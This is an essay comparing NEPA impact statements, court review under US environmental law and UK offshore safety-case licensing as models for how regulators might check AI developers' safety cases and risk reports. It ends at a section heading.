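# How regulators can check risk assessments written by the developers they oversee

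## Who writes impact statements and AI safety cases

The organisation that wants to carry out a dangerous project usually writes the assessment of its risks. A mining company has already surveyed the ore and the groundwater, and a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models has the model, the test results and the staff who ran the tests. A regulator starts with almost none of this and would have to spend heavily to gather it. But the organisation that knows most about the risk also gains most from approval, and it can bias the assessment without stating anything false by choosing which effects to study and which tests to run. Environmental law has dealt with this problem for more than fifty years. The problem arose recently in AI governance, when developers began to argue in writing that their models are safe enough to release.

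Most of the experience comes from the United States, where President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. The act requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. If the effects may be significant, the agency must write a full study, called an environmental impact statement. *The National Environmental Policy Act* (Luther 2008), a background study for Congress, recounts that supporters of such a law thought federal agencies were neither able nor inclined to weigh environmental effects on their own. An early Senate version asked only for a "finding" by the responsible official that the agency had studied the impact. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills replaced the finding with a "detailed statement" and required certain other agencies to review it. Outsiders can dispute a detailed statement far more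 easily than an official's assurance that a study took place.

### The steps of a NEPA review

A company that wants to open a mine on federal land needs approval from the Bureau of Land Management. That approval is a federal action, so NEPA applies even though the mine is private. The company writes the application and is responsible for it, and may have begun its environmental studies well before applying. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, issued rules in 1978 that it withdrew in 2025. Its *Regulations For Implementing The Procedural Provisions Of The National Environmental Policy Act* (2005), a reprint of those rules, directed agencies to advise prospective applicants about the studies they would need later.

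One federal agency serves as the lead agency and is legally responsible for the impact statement, no matter who drafts it. Under the 1978 rules, when agencies could not agree on which should lead, the size of an agency's involvement and its power to approve the project each counted for more than its expertise in the environmental effects.

The agency then picks one of three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, and usually no assessment is needed. If no exclusion applies, and the agency expects no significant effects or cannot tell, it prepares an environmental assessment, a short study generally limited to 75 pages and one year. This leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full impact statement, which is generally limited to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for extraordinarily complex projects. According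 to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), more than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the act. Historically, about 95 percent or more have received exclusions, about 4 percent a short assessment and 1 percent or less a full statement.

Those shares are estimates, because most agencies count only their impact statements. The Federal Highway Administration counted everything. Luther reports that in 2005 it excluded 84 percent of its highway projects, wrote short assessments for 9 percent, and wrote full statements for 7 percent. The excluded projects took 81.5 percent of the money, so the average excluded project cost nearly as much as the average project overall.

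Anyone checking an assessment therefore has to look first at the choice of review level, since an excluded action leaves almost nothing to read. The agency is responsible for that choice. The 2023 amendments to NEPA, as published on the federal site govinfo, let it use any reliable data source when choosing. They require new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable, so the applicant's own surveys may be the only data the agency has. Significance is also a matter of judgement, since losing one acre may be trivial in a 2,000-acre wetland but serious in a two-acre one.

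If the mine needs a full statement, the lead agency publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and decides which issues need close study and which the statement can leave out. Under the 1978 rules, the draft that followed had to give the project's purpose, the need for it, the reasonable alternatives, the present state of the area, the effects of each alternative and the names of the people who prepared the document. The rules called the section on alternatives the "heart" of the document. If the drafter words the purpose narrowly enough, the applicant's own plan becomes the only way to meet it. Luther notes that the accepted reading of the rules forbids a purpose that narrow.

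According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, an unofficial summary of the US Code as it stood before December 2026, the lead agency may let a project's sponsor prepare a short assessment or a full impact statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency remains responsible for the final content. A mining company can therefore write the draft that the Bureau of Land Management has to defend. When the project is the government's own, such as a flood-control scheme of the Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that proposes the project is also responsible for the assessment.

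The public and other agencies then comment on the draft. In December 1970 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to examine every impact statement, publish its comments and refer any unsatisfactory proposal to the Council on Environmental Quality. Neither body can enforce NEPA's requirements. The lead agency responds to the comments and corrects faults in the draft in a final statement. Finally, it writes a record of decision stating what it has chosen, which alternatives it considered and whether it has adopted all practicable means of avoiding harm.

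NEPA does not require the agency to refuse a harmful mine. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Courts check whether the agency seriously considered the effects, known as taking a "hard look", but leave the decision to the agency. Other statutes, such as the Clean Water Act, may still stop the project.

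On 3 December 2026 President Donald Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which amends NEPA. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's energy trade report *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The text that the sponsors presented to their colleagues, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), describes the product of a review as an "informational document" and adds that the procedure mandates no particular outcome, which is close to what the courts had already held. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that backs the reform, notes that the reform writes public comment into the statute. In a memo opposing the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder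 (2026) expected more exclusions, a narrower definition of the actions that trigger review, and state or tribal reviews in place of federal ones with no requirement that they be adequate. If that forecast holds, fewer projects will produce a federal assessment that anyone can dispute.

### The structure of a safety case

An impact statement sets out consequences and leaves the agency to reach a conclusion, whereas a safety case starts with a conclusion and argues for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases became established in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers in those industries had assured safety by following set design rules, which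 critics said gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim states the objective, such as a limit on the chance of a disaster. Arguments break the top claim into smaller claims and explain why it holds if they do. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smallest claims. The author also has to state which system and conditions of use the case applies to. The author bears the burden of proof, and a reader should presume the system unsafe until convinced by the argument.

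This five-line safety case for an imaginary AI model is drastically shortened. It adapts a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who do not present theirs as sufficient for any real system. It uses what they call an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries.

| Line | Text of the case | Where a reviewer could object |
|---|---|---|
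| 1. Scope | The model runs on the developer's servers. Anyone with a free account can use it, and software flags suspicious use to staff. | A thief could copy the model and run it without the monitoring. |
| 2. Top claim | In any year the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. | The limit may be too lax, and nobody can measure so small a chance directly. |
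| 3. Argument | The model could cause such an event only through a biological attack or a cyberattack, and it is too weak to contribute enough to either. | The list may omit a route to disaster. |
| 4. Supporting claim | The model will stay below the danger line for both kinds of attack for a year, even as users find better ways to prompt it. | The line may sit too high, or a year's improvement may exceed the allowance. |
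| 5. Evidence | The model scored below the line in the developer's tests, and outside experts who tried to draw dangerous help from it failed. | The experts may have had too little time, or the tests may have missed what the model can really do. |

Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt one of these steps a defeater. The author has to answer each defeater or openly accept it.

The objection to line 2 shows how much the case relies on argument. If the yearly risk is constant, T years without a disaster show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the risk is below about 3/T. To establish a yearly risk of one in ten million from experience alone, the developer would need about 30 million years without a disaster. The test scores in line 5 cannot make up for that much missing evidence on their own. The case therefore depends on lines 3 and 4, which rest on expert judgement about whether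 the list of routes is complete and the danger line is in the right place. A reviewer who only reran the tests could confirm every score without examining those judgements, which are the weakest step in the case.

In the usual process described by Buhl and colleagues, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they are. Critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review.

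### Risk reports and company safety frameworks

AI developers also write company safety frameworks, which resemble safety cases but serve a different purpose. A framework is a policy for all of a developer's most capable models. It names the capabilities that would be dangerous, sets thresholds for them and lists the safeguards that a model over a threshold would need. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks and four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had done so.

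A developer can show that its model stayed under every threshold in its framework and still lack a safety case. That result shows only that the company followed its own plan. A safety case must also explain why a model under those thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way. In the five-line example, the developer could use the scores in line 5 to prove compliance, but would have to use lines 3 and 4 to justify the thresholds.

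In a risk report, a developer describes its models' risks and its safeguards. Some risk reports contain a full safety case. Others may present test results and precautions without claiming that together they make the risk acceptable. A reviewer can correct factual errors in such a report, but it has no conclusion about whether the risk is acceptable for the reviewer to overturn.

### What depends on each document

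An impact statement can predict that a mine will ruin a stream and still serve its purpose, provided the prediction is sound, and the agency may approve the mine anyway. A safety case that predicted comparable harm would fail, so its writer has a stronger motive to leave out bad news. But the reviewer of a safety case has a clearer target, because one flawed step can invalidate the conclusion. An impact statement must also compare the project with alternatives, whereas a safety case can defend a single system without asking whether a safer design would have served as well.

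The mining company cannot dig until the Bureau of Land Management decides, so a public authority has to consider the impact statement, and the public sees a draft while there is still time to object. An AI developer often writes a safety case for its own managers. There may be no permit that depends on it, even where a statute now requires the developer to write or publish something similar. The developer, rather than a lead agency, is responsible for the text, and in many cases it also makes the decision that the safety case informs.

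### Contesting, rejecting and independent checking

People who call for a "check" on these documents may mean different things. Contesting means that an outsider objects. For example, a resident comments that the groundwater survey left out the dry season, or a researcher publishes a reason to doubt line 4 of the safety case. Rejecting means that an authority refuses the assessment, or refuses the project because of it. Independent checking means that someone other than the author redoes or tests the work, for example by drilling new wells or running new attacks on the model.

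A review of a risk assessment can concern procedure or substance. Procedural review covers whether the author made the assessment properly and the decision-maker considered it. Substantive review covers whether the conclusion is correct and the risk acceptable. If a mine's assessment leaves out the dry season, a resident who complains about the omission is objecting to procedure. A neighbour who argues that the mine will drain the town's wells, and that no amount of ore is worth that, is objecting to substance.

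Under NEPA, outsiders can contest an impact statement in several ways, from commenting on the draft to suing, although plaintiffs have historically taken fewer than 1 percent of actions under the act to court. Getting a statement rejected is harder. The lead agency can send an applicant's draft back or deny the permit, but once it has adopted the statement, it is defending its own text. Joule Post reports that under the December 2026 law, a court that finds a statement inadequate can only return the review to the agency for correction while the project proceeds. The lead agency has good reason to independently check the applicant's data, since it must answer for them, but none of the steps requires anyone to repeat the applicant's fieldwork.

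The practical obstacle to independently checking an AI safety case is access to the model. Anyone can contest a published safety case, though the developer may have no duty to reply. To test its claims, a reviewer needs to use the model at length, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and only the developer can allow that unless a law provides otherwise. By contrast, a hydrologist who doubts a mining company's figures can at least take samples from the river downstream.

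## The case for court review

A hydrologist who samples a river and finds a mining company's figures wrong cannot stop the mine. Someone has to make the Bureau of Land Management respond, and people who want developers' assessments checked disagree about who that should be. Some would let outsiders sue, while others would rely on independent reviewers or a regulator with the power to refuse approval. Critics think the burden of heavier checking of any kind outweighs the harm it prevents. Court review has a long record because opponents of federal projects have sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) since the year it took effect.

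Supporters of court review argue that a regulator may lack the staff to find a gap in an assessment, or may want the project to go ahead. People who live downstream have a reason to look for the gap, often know the area better than the agency does, and pay for the search themselves. The agency cannot tell in advance which assessments they will take to court, so it has to write every contentious one for a hostile reader, disclosing bad news, answering objections in writing and keeping the documents behind each conclusion. Because the agency does this before any judge rules, outsiders gain something even from a lawsuit they lose.

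Because so few actions reach a court, most of the benefit has to come from agencies anticipating a lawsuit. *Major Cases Interpreting the National Environmental Policy Act*, a digest of court decisions, summarises *Hanly v. Kleindienst*, a 1972 dispute over a jail in New York City. The appeals court expected agencies in doubtful cases to write a full impact statement rather than risk a long lawsuit over whether they needed one. In 2025 a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court complained that fear of litigation had led agencies to take ever more time and write ever longer statements. Both courts believed that the threat of a lawsuit changes what agencies write, though they differed over whether this was welcome, and neither measured whether the longer documents were more accurate.

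### How judges made NEPA enforceable

NEPA contains no general right to sue. Its one provision on lawsuits, added in 2023, lets a project's sponsor take an agency to court for missing a deadline. The Congressional Research Service reports that when conservation groups tried to join such a case over a Montana mine, the court remarked that the provision did not seem designed for them. Most other plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies' final decisions. Scholars still debate whether Congress expected anyone to use that statute to enforce NEPA, but judges settled the point in practice in a 1971 case about nuclear power.

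The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed nuclear plants, had permitted the construction of two at Calvert Cliffs on the Chesapeake Bay before NEPA took effect. In December 1970 it issued rules for applying the new act. Applicants would write their own environmental reports, and the Commission's staff would write the detailed statement that NEPA required. The statement would then go to the board that held hearings on the licence, but the board could ignore every effect other than radiation unless the staff or an outside party raised it. Three further rules narrowed the review:

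- The board could not consider those other effects at all in proceedings announced before March 1971.
- The Commission would accept certificates from other agencies that a plant met their environmental standards, and would make no evaluation of its own.
- It would not consider design changes or a pause at plants already under construction until they applied for an operating licence.

Environmental groups challenged all four rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told the Commission to rewrite them. NEPA requires the detailed statement to "accompany" a proposal through an agency's review, and the court held that merely passing the statement along with the proposal was not enough. It wrote that the Commission could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for somebody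 to object. The Commission had to weigh the environmental effects itself at each stage, early enough that design changes were still affordable.

The ruling on certificates is relevant to any assessment that relies on someone else's standard. A certificate showed that a plant's discharges would stay within a limit, but not that the electricity was worth the damage those discharges would still do. Only the Commission was in a position to weigh the two. Similarly, an AI developer that reports only that its model stayed under every threshold in its own framework hasn't shown that the model's benefits are worth the remaining risks.

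The judges also distinguished NEPA's general environmental goals from its procedural duties. The goals left agencies discretion, so a court probably could not overturn a decision on its merits. But the procedural duties were strict, and a court had to overturn any decision that an agency reached without considering the environment fully and in good faith. This distinction is the source of outsiders' leverage over agencies, and the Supreme Court later used it to limit that leverage.

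Some of the court's reasoning was open to doubt from the start. The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) called the Commission's reading of the clause on certificates as reasonable as the court's. It also said the two senators who negotiated the clause had clearly taken the Commission's side on water quality. Enforcement of the Act, a short statute, has always depended heavily on how judges choose to read it.

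### What a plaintiff has to show

A resident who wants a court to examine the mine's impact statement faces several hurdles. The Congressional Research Service described them in September 2025, before the latest amendments to NEPA.

The resident must wait for the Bureau's decision, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only final agency action and a draft statement is not final. The resident also needs standing, the personal stake that the Constitution requires of anyone who sues in federal court. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury, a link between the injury and the agency's conduct, and a remedy that a court can order. Courts relax the test for people who complain of a faulty procedure. These plaintiffs still need a concrete interest that the procedure protects, but they only have to show that the agency might conceivably change its decision after a proper review.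 Someone who fishes in the river or enjoys looking at it can qualify, but a rival mining company that fears only for its profits cannot, nor can a citizen whose objection is the same as everybody else's. An organisation may sue on behalf of a member who qualifies.

Courts also expect plaintiffs to have raised their objection during the comment period, unless the flaw is too obvious to need pointing out. The agency, in turn, has to address the comments it receives. For example, the US Fish and Wildlife Service issued a permit for construction that might disturb a pair of bald eagles. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2018) accepted the Service's treatment of alternatives, but held that it had acted arbitrarily by failing to address comments that asked for more time to comment.

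The judge reviews the administrative record, the documents that the agency had before it when it decided, and normally accepts the facts as the agency found them. Keeping to the record stops an agency from offering better reasons after somebody sues, and it can bring to light internal papers about how the agency reached its conclusion. But the court does not gather new evidence, so if the applicant's survey is wrong and nothing in the record reveals it, the judge will not find out. Objectors therefore have to get their own evidence into the record before the agency decides.

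Courts usually ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", and they recognise four main grounds for finding that it was. The table applies these grounds to the mine and to an imaginary federal agency that has approved the five-line AI safety case shown earlier.

| Ground | Approval of the mine | Approval of the AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. | The Bureau rejects a safer waste site because an official's relative owns the land. | The agency accepts a weak argument to help the developer beat a foreign rival, although the statute concerns only safety. |
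| The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. | The statement never mentions the dry season. | Nobody considers that a thief could copy the model. |
| The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. | Test wells show the water table falling, and the statement predicts no change. | Outside experts drew dangerous help from the model, and the agency writes that they failed. |
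| The explanation is too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of view. | The statement assumes that no rain will fall on the waste heap for thirty years. | The agency assumes that no user will find a better way to prompt the model for a year. |

None of these grounds lets a judge decide that the mine is a bad idea or the risk too high. But judges require a rational connection between the facts and the conclusion, and they can often test it without scientific training. The digest describes a 1990 case, *Marble Mountain Audubon Society v. Rice*, in which the US Forest Service planned to log a burnt area between two wildernesses and concluded that an unlogged corridor would be enough for wildlife. The judges found no discussion of the corridor in either of the two older documents the Service relied on, and they blocked the logging.

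Court review helps less when the applicant has shaped the whole document. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), also in the digest, the port authority of Toledo, Ohio, wanted a cargo hub at an airport and hired the consultants who wrote the impact statement. The statement compared only approving the expansion and not approving it, which the majority found reasonable. A dissenting judge thought the aviation regulator should have been more sceptical of "self-serving statements from a prime beneficiary of the project".

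A plaintiff who wins can obtain three main remedies. The court can send the decision back to the agency for more work (remand), cancel the decision or the assessment (vacatur), or order someone to act or to stop, for example by halting construction (injunction). In NEPA cases, courts treated vacatur as the ordinary remedy, though some first weighed the seriousness of the defect against the disruption that cancelling would cause. A permanent injunction is harder to get, because the plaintiff has to show an irreparable injury that money cannot make good, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour stopping the work. Even then, the court may lift the injunction once the agency has corrected its assessment, and the agency may approve the same project again.

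The law of December 2026 leaves remand as the only remedy courts can order. Much of what agencies and applicants feared from a lawsuit was the delay from a vacatur or an injunction. If that fear is why agencies wrote carefully, the new law weakens the strongest argument for court review.

### An assessment that followed its conclusion

The administrative record in the Ninth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007) showed that the Forest Service had gathered data to justify a decision it had already made. President George W. Bush had announced a programme against catastrophic wildfires in August 2002. On 11 September, the Service's deputy chief announced a plan to create a categorical exclusion, which would exempt projects to clear and burn forest fuel from individual assessment. The deputy chief also asked regional offices for data on past projects, explaining that the Service would put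 the information "to good use supporting a categorical exclusion".

The offices supplied data on 2,500 projects covering more than 2.5 million acres. The Service then published its proposal, received about 39,000 comments and adopted the exclusion in June 2003. The exclusion covered clearing on up to 1,000 acres and burning on up to 4,500 acres at a time, potentially in any national forest.

The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued and lost in the trial court. The appeals court reversed. An agency may not examine data merely to support a conclusion it has already reached, the judges held, because NEPA exists to inform the decision. They then compared the exclusion with the government's own summary of the data:

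- Twelve of the surveyed projects had caused significant effects. The summary did not identify what had made them harmful, so the exclusion contained nothing to keep similar projects out.
- Seventy-four had caused temporary erosion, sterilised soil or sediment in water. The summary dismissed this damage as local and minor without giving figures.
- Most of the surveyed projects had included measures to limit the damage, and the exclusion did not require any.
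- The Service conceded that it had not studied the combined effect of many projects.

Outsiders, including some public authorities, had supplied part of the case against the exclusion. Arizona's wildlife department pointed to a recent timber sale, presented as fire prevention, that had allowed loggers to cut large ponderosa pines, which resist fire. The court held that the Service had not adequately explained why, despite such objections, there was no real dispute about the effects.

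Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who concurred, thought that clearing brush near towns was common sense and doubted that the exclusion would do cumulative harm. He still voted against the government because its lawyers could not point to anything in the record that supported his view. A judge who favours a project can reject its assessment for lack of evidence. Because the ruling was about that lack of evidence, it does not establish that the exclusion would have damaged the forests.

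The court ordered an injunction only after the exclusion had been in force for four and a half years, and the order exempted projects that the Service had approved before the lawsuit began. The judges also based the duty to study combined effects on the 1978 rules, which no longer apply. Their objection to gathering data to support a conclusion already reached depends less on those rules, because they derived it from the purpose of NEPA.

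The most damaging evidence was a sentence in an official's request to colleagues. If a manager at an AI company asked staff for test results to support a release date already chosen, the message would be in the company's files and would enter an administrative record only if the company had to give it to an agency.

### How the Supreme Court confined review to procedure

Soon after *Calvert Cliffs*, some appeals courts began to demand more than NEPA's text required. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed two such decisions in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). In one, an appeals court had overturned a nuclear rule because it considered the procedure for testing the evidence inadequate, although the regulator had followed every step the statutes required. The Supreme Court held that courts may not add steps of their own. It reasoned that if judges could demand the ideal procedure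 afterwards, agencies could never predict what would satisfy a court and would hold the equivalent of a trial over every rule. The lower court could still check whether the record supported the rule.

The other decision concerned reactors at Midland, Michigan. A group called Saginaw argued that the impact statement should have considered energy conservation as an alternative. The justices said that an agency does not have to consider every conceivable alternative, and that objectors must make their point specifically enough for the agency to act on it. A comment must show why an alleged mistake might have affected the result. Saginaw had declined to elaborate when the regulator invited it to. Critics of an AI safety case would often struggle to meet this standard even if they were willing to elaborate. They may suspect the tests missed a dangerous ability, but without access to the model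 they cannot show how much that matters.

In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council, Inc. v. Karlen* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed how much weight an agency must give environmental effects in its final decision. The federal housing department planned low-income housing on Manhattan's West Side. It had considered other sites but rejected them because moving the project would cause delay. An appeals court held that environmental factors, such as crowding low-income housing into one area, should have been decisive. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that once an agency has considered the environmental effects, a court may not tell it how to rank them against other concerns.

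According to *NEPA, Tipping and the Siting of Low-Income Public Housing*, an article critical of the ruling, the dispute had by then produced six decisions in almost six years, and an injunction had blocked the building since 1975. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Charting the Boundaries of NEPA's Substantive Mandate* (1980) noted that no plaintiff had yet won a case by arguing that a project violated NEPA's substantive goals. Opponents could delay the tower for years on procedural grounds without being able to get a court to rule that it was the wrong choice.

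The Supreme Court applied this reasoning strictly in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and an appeals court had required a complete plan to reduce the environmental damage. The Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss ways to reduce damage, but not to produce a finished plan. It said the Service could have approved the resort without violating the Act even if it expected the loss of the entire local mule deer herd, as long as it had followed the required procedure. A similar AI statute would let an agency approve a model described as dangerous in its own risk assessment.

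### *Seven County* and the deference courts now owe

The Uinta Basin in Utah produces a waxy crude oil that trucks carry out over mountain roads. In 2020 a group of seven counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line to carry the oil out. The Board published a draft environmental impact statement, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and issued the final statement in August 2021. The Supreme Court's majority counted more than 3,600 pages in the final statement, while the concurring justices counted 600 pages of report, plus appendices and replies to comments.

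The Board studied the railway's own effects, including those on wetlands and air quality. It noted but did not fully analyse the effects of more oil drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. It estimated that the extra oil could add between 0.04 and 0.1 percent to global greenhouse-gas emissions; the upper figure is roughly Sweden's share. But it reasoned that it did not regulate oil, and that a railway must carry any cargo customers reasonably ask it to. It approved the line in December 2021. One member dissented, arguing that the line's "entire purpose" was to stimulate oil production.

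The oil trains would run close to the Colorado River in Eagle County, Colorado, which sued along with several environmental groups. They won at the D.C. Circuit in *Eagle County, Colorado v. Surface Transportation Board* (2023). The court held that the drilling and refining were foreseeable and that the Board could have refused the line because of them. It vacated both the impact statement and the approval. It also found serious errors in the Board's study of the existing track and the river, and the railway's backers did not challenge those findings in the Supreme Court.

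On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them. He wrote that judges still decide what NEPA's words mean, but the agency decides how much detail to include, which effects are significant, which alternatives are feasible and how far to trace indirect effects. He said courts should accept those choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

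The majority added a firmer rule about other projects. An agency must consider pollution from the railway even if wind or water carries it far away, but it need not study separate projects that the railway might encourage, such as new oil wells, even if it can foresee them. The justices stressed that the Board had no authority over wells or refineries.

They also limited vacatur, the cancelling of an agency's approval. A flawed impact statement does not necessarily justify it, at least where nothing suggests that a fuller study could have led the agency to refuse. A commentary published by the American College of Environmental Lawyers called this a "no harm-no foul" rule. To have an approval cancelled, plaintiffs may have to suggest what the missing study would have led the agency to do, which is awkward when their complaint is that the agency never did that study.

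Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. In her view, the Board could ignore the oil industry's effects because the statute it administers gave it no power to reject a railway over them. By that reasoning, an agency with more power to prevent harm would have a greater duty to study it.

The two opinions could lead to different results for AI. Suppose an agency had to approve the release of a model, and other companies planned to build products on it. Under the majority's reasoning, the agency might treat those products as separate projects and leave them out of the assessment. Under Sotomayor's, it would have to study them if it could refuse the release because of what others would do with the model.

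Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the Court cut NEPA back under the guise of a "course correction". In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Glicksman (2025) remarks on how suddenly deference to agencies had become a "bedrock principle". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) describes the effect as uncertain and suggests that the ruling may restate, or perhaps tighten, a "rule of reason" that courts already applied. An agency that gathered its data to fit a conclusion, as the Forest Service did, would probably still lose, but a plaintiff who wants a broader or more detailed study now has a much weaker case.

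The case also gives some support to the claim that outsiders gain from lawsuits they lose. The Board published its emissions estimate, although the Supreme Court later held that NEPA did not require it to study the oil's effects. The D.C. Circuit had already demanded more work on indirect effects in other cases, so the Board may well have published the figure because of the threat of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court's ruling removed most of that threat, so agencies now have less reason to publish such estimates.

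### Carrying the model over to AI

Several scholars have proposed something like NEPA for algorithms. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a framework for public agencies that use software to help make decisions about people. An agency would assess a system before buying it, publish the assessment, invite comments and let outside researchers examine the system. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment. The framework is close to the environmental model because a public body makes the decision, and someone who loses a benefit because of the software has an obvious injury.

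Andrew Selbst, a law professor, examined assessments by private companies in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He wanted the assessments to make companies think about harm early and to produce documents that policymakers could learn from. He expected companies to reshape the first aim to avoid liability and suit their existing management routines, but thought the documents could still be useful. His argument supports the duty to keep a record more than it supports lawsuits.

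*A relationship and not a thing* (2022), by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, argues that developers hold most of the information about their systems and that courts often do not recognise the harms algorithms cause as injuries. It proposes giving the public procedural rights to assessment documents, so that people with similar complaints could find one another and contest a system together. These rights would help plaintiffs gather evidence and organise, but a court would still need a decision to review.

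When a company writes an AI safety case for its own board, a court has no agency decision to review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies. Requiring the company to send the safety case to an agency would change little if the agency only kept it on file. Congress could create a reviewable decision by requiring an agency to approve a model before release, and the safety case would then serve as an applicant's draft. A federal agency also makes a decision that a court might review when it buys a model, but that decision covers only the agency's own use of the model.

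Congress could instead let outsiders sue the developer directly. The court would then owe no deference to an agency, and could order the company to hand over internal documents. But the court would have no agency reasoning to review, so it might have to decide for itself whether the safety case was sound. The NEPA cases offer little guidance on how to do that.

Finding a plaintiff would be hardest for the gravest risks. A person whom an AI system has wrongly denied a loan can show an injury, but federal courts turn away people whose grievance everyone shares, such as the fear that a model will help a terrorist start a pandemic. Congress could relax the test for standing by creating a right to a proper assessment, but the plaintiff would still need a concrete interest of their own. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so a state legislature could let more people sue. A developer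 would have no such difficulty if an agency refused to approve its model, because it would have both a decision to challenge and a clear financial injury. A law that created an approval process without addressing standing could therefore leave courts hearing mostly from developers.

If an agency approved a model based on a summary of the test results, its record would contain only that summary, and a judge could not tell whether the full results contradicted it. The statute would also have to require the developer to submit the full results, including any that counted against release, and let objectors see enough of them to comment.

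Even with all of this in place, courts may be too slow. The Supreme Court ruled on the Utah railway about three and a half years after the Board approved it, and construction had not begun. Over the same period, an AI developer may replace its model several times. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, no court can recall the copies. In environmental cases, judges could often act before the damage was done because the applicant needed a permit to start work and the judges could cancel it. Courts could do the same for AI only if somebody had the power to withhold a permit.

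## The case for a regulator that can refuse

A British oil company may not operate an offshore platform until a public regulator has accepted its safety case. People who want a similar rule for AI argue that a duty to study a risk, such as the one NEPA imposes, does not make anyone reduce it. They would require the developer to convince an expert authority that it has controlled the danger before proceeding.

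The power to refuse shifts the consequences of missing evidence onto the developer. If a mining company's survey omits the dry season, a licensing authority can withhold permission until the company surveys that season. Unlike a court, it can also demand new data, send inspectors to the site, judge the science for itself and act before anyone sues.

### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, started a pump that was under maintenance. The day shift had removed its safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate, and the night shift did not know. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform's walls could resist fire but not a blast, and the explosion disabled the control room. Neighbouring platforms kept producing while the fire spread to the gas pipelines, and 167 people died in the disaster.

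The Department of Energy, which both promoted oil production and regulated its safety, had inspected the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspection too superficial to reveal how poorly the system for handing over maintenance work was operating. In his 1990 report he recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and that responsibility for offshore safety pass to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. Regulations made in 1992 required safety cases by law, and existing platforms had until November 1995 to have theirs accepted or stop operating.

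The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, that it has assessed and controlled the risks, and that its management can keep them under control. On a platform like Piper Alpha, an assessor might ask how the night shift learns which pumps are out of service, whether the walls would survive an explosion as well as a fire, and who can order neighbouring platforms to stop pumping if the control room is destroyed. The assessor can ask these questions without knowing the platform better than the operator does, because the operator has to produce the answers. A poor answer is a reason to withhold acceptance.

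Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied with the operator's approach. The regulator does not certify every calculation, and the operator remains responsible for safety. But the operator must then follow the procedures described in its safety case, so the regulator can enforce promises the operator made to win acceptance. Later versions of the regulations also require a thorough review at least every five years, and new acceptance for major changes. Assessors usually raise objections during the review and the operator revises the case in response, so the number of formal refusals is a poor measure of how strict the regulator is.

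No accident on that scale has happened on a platform in UK waters since. This can't be attributed to the safety case alone, because the government also imposed specific rules, including a 1989 requirement for emergency shut-off valves on pipelines.

### Permission in stages

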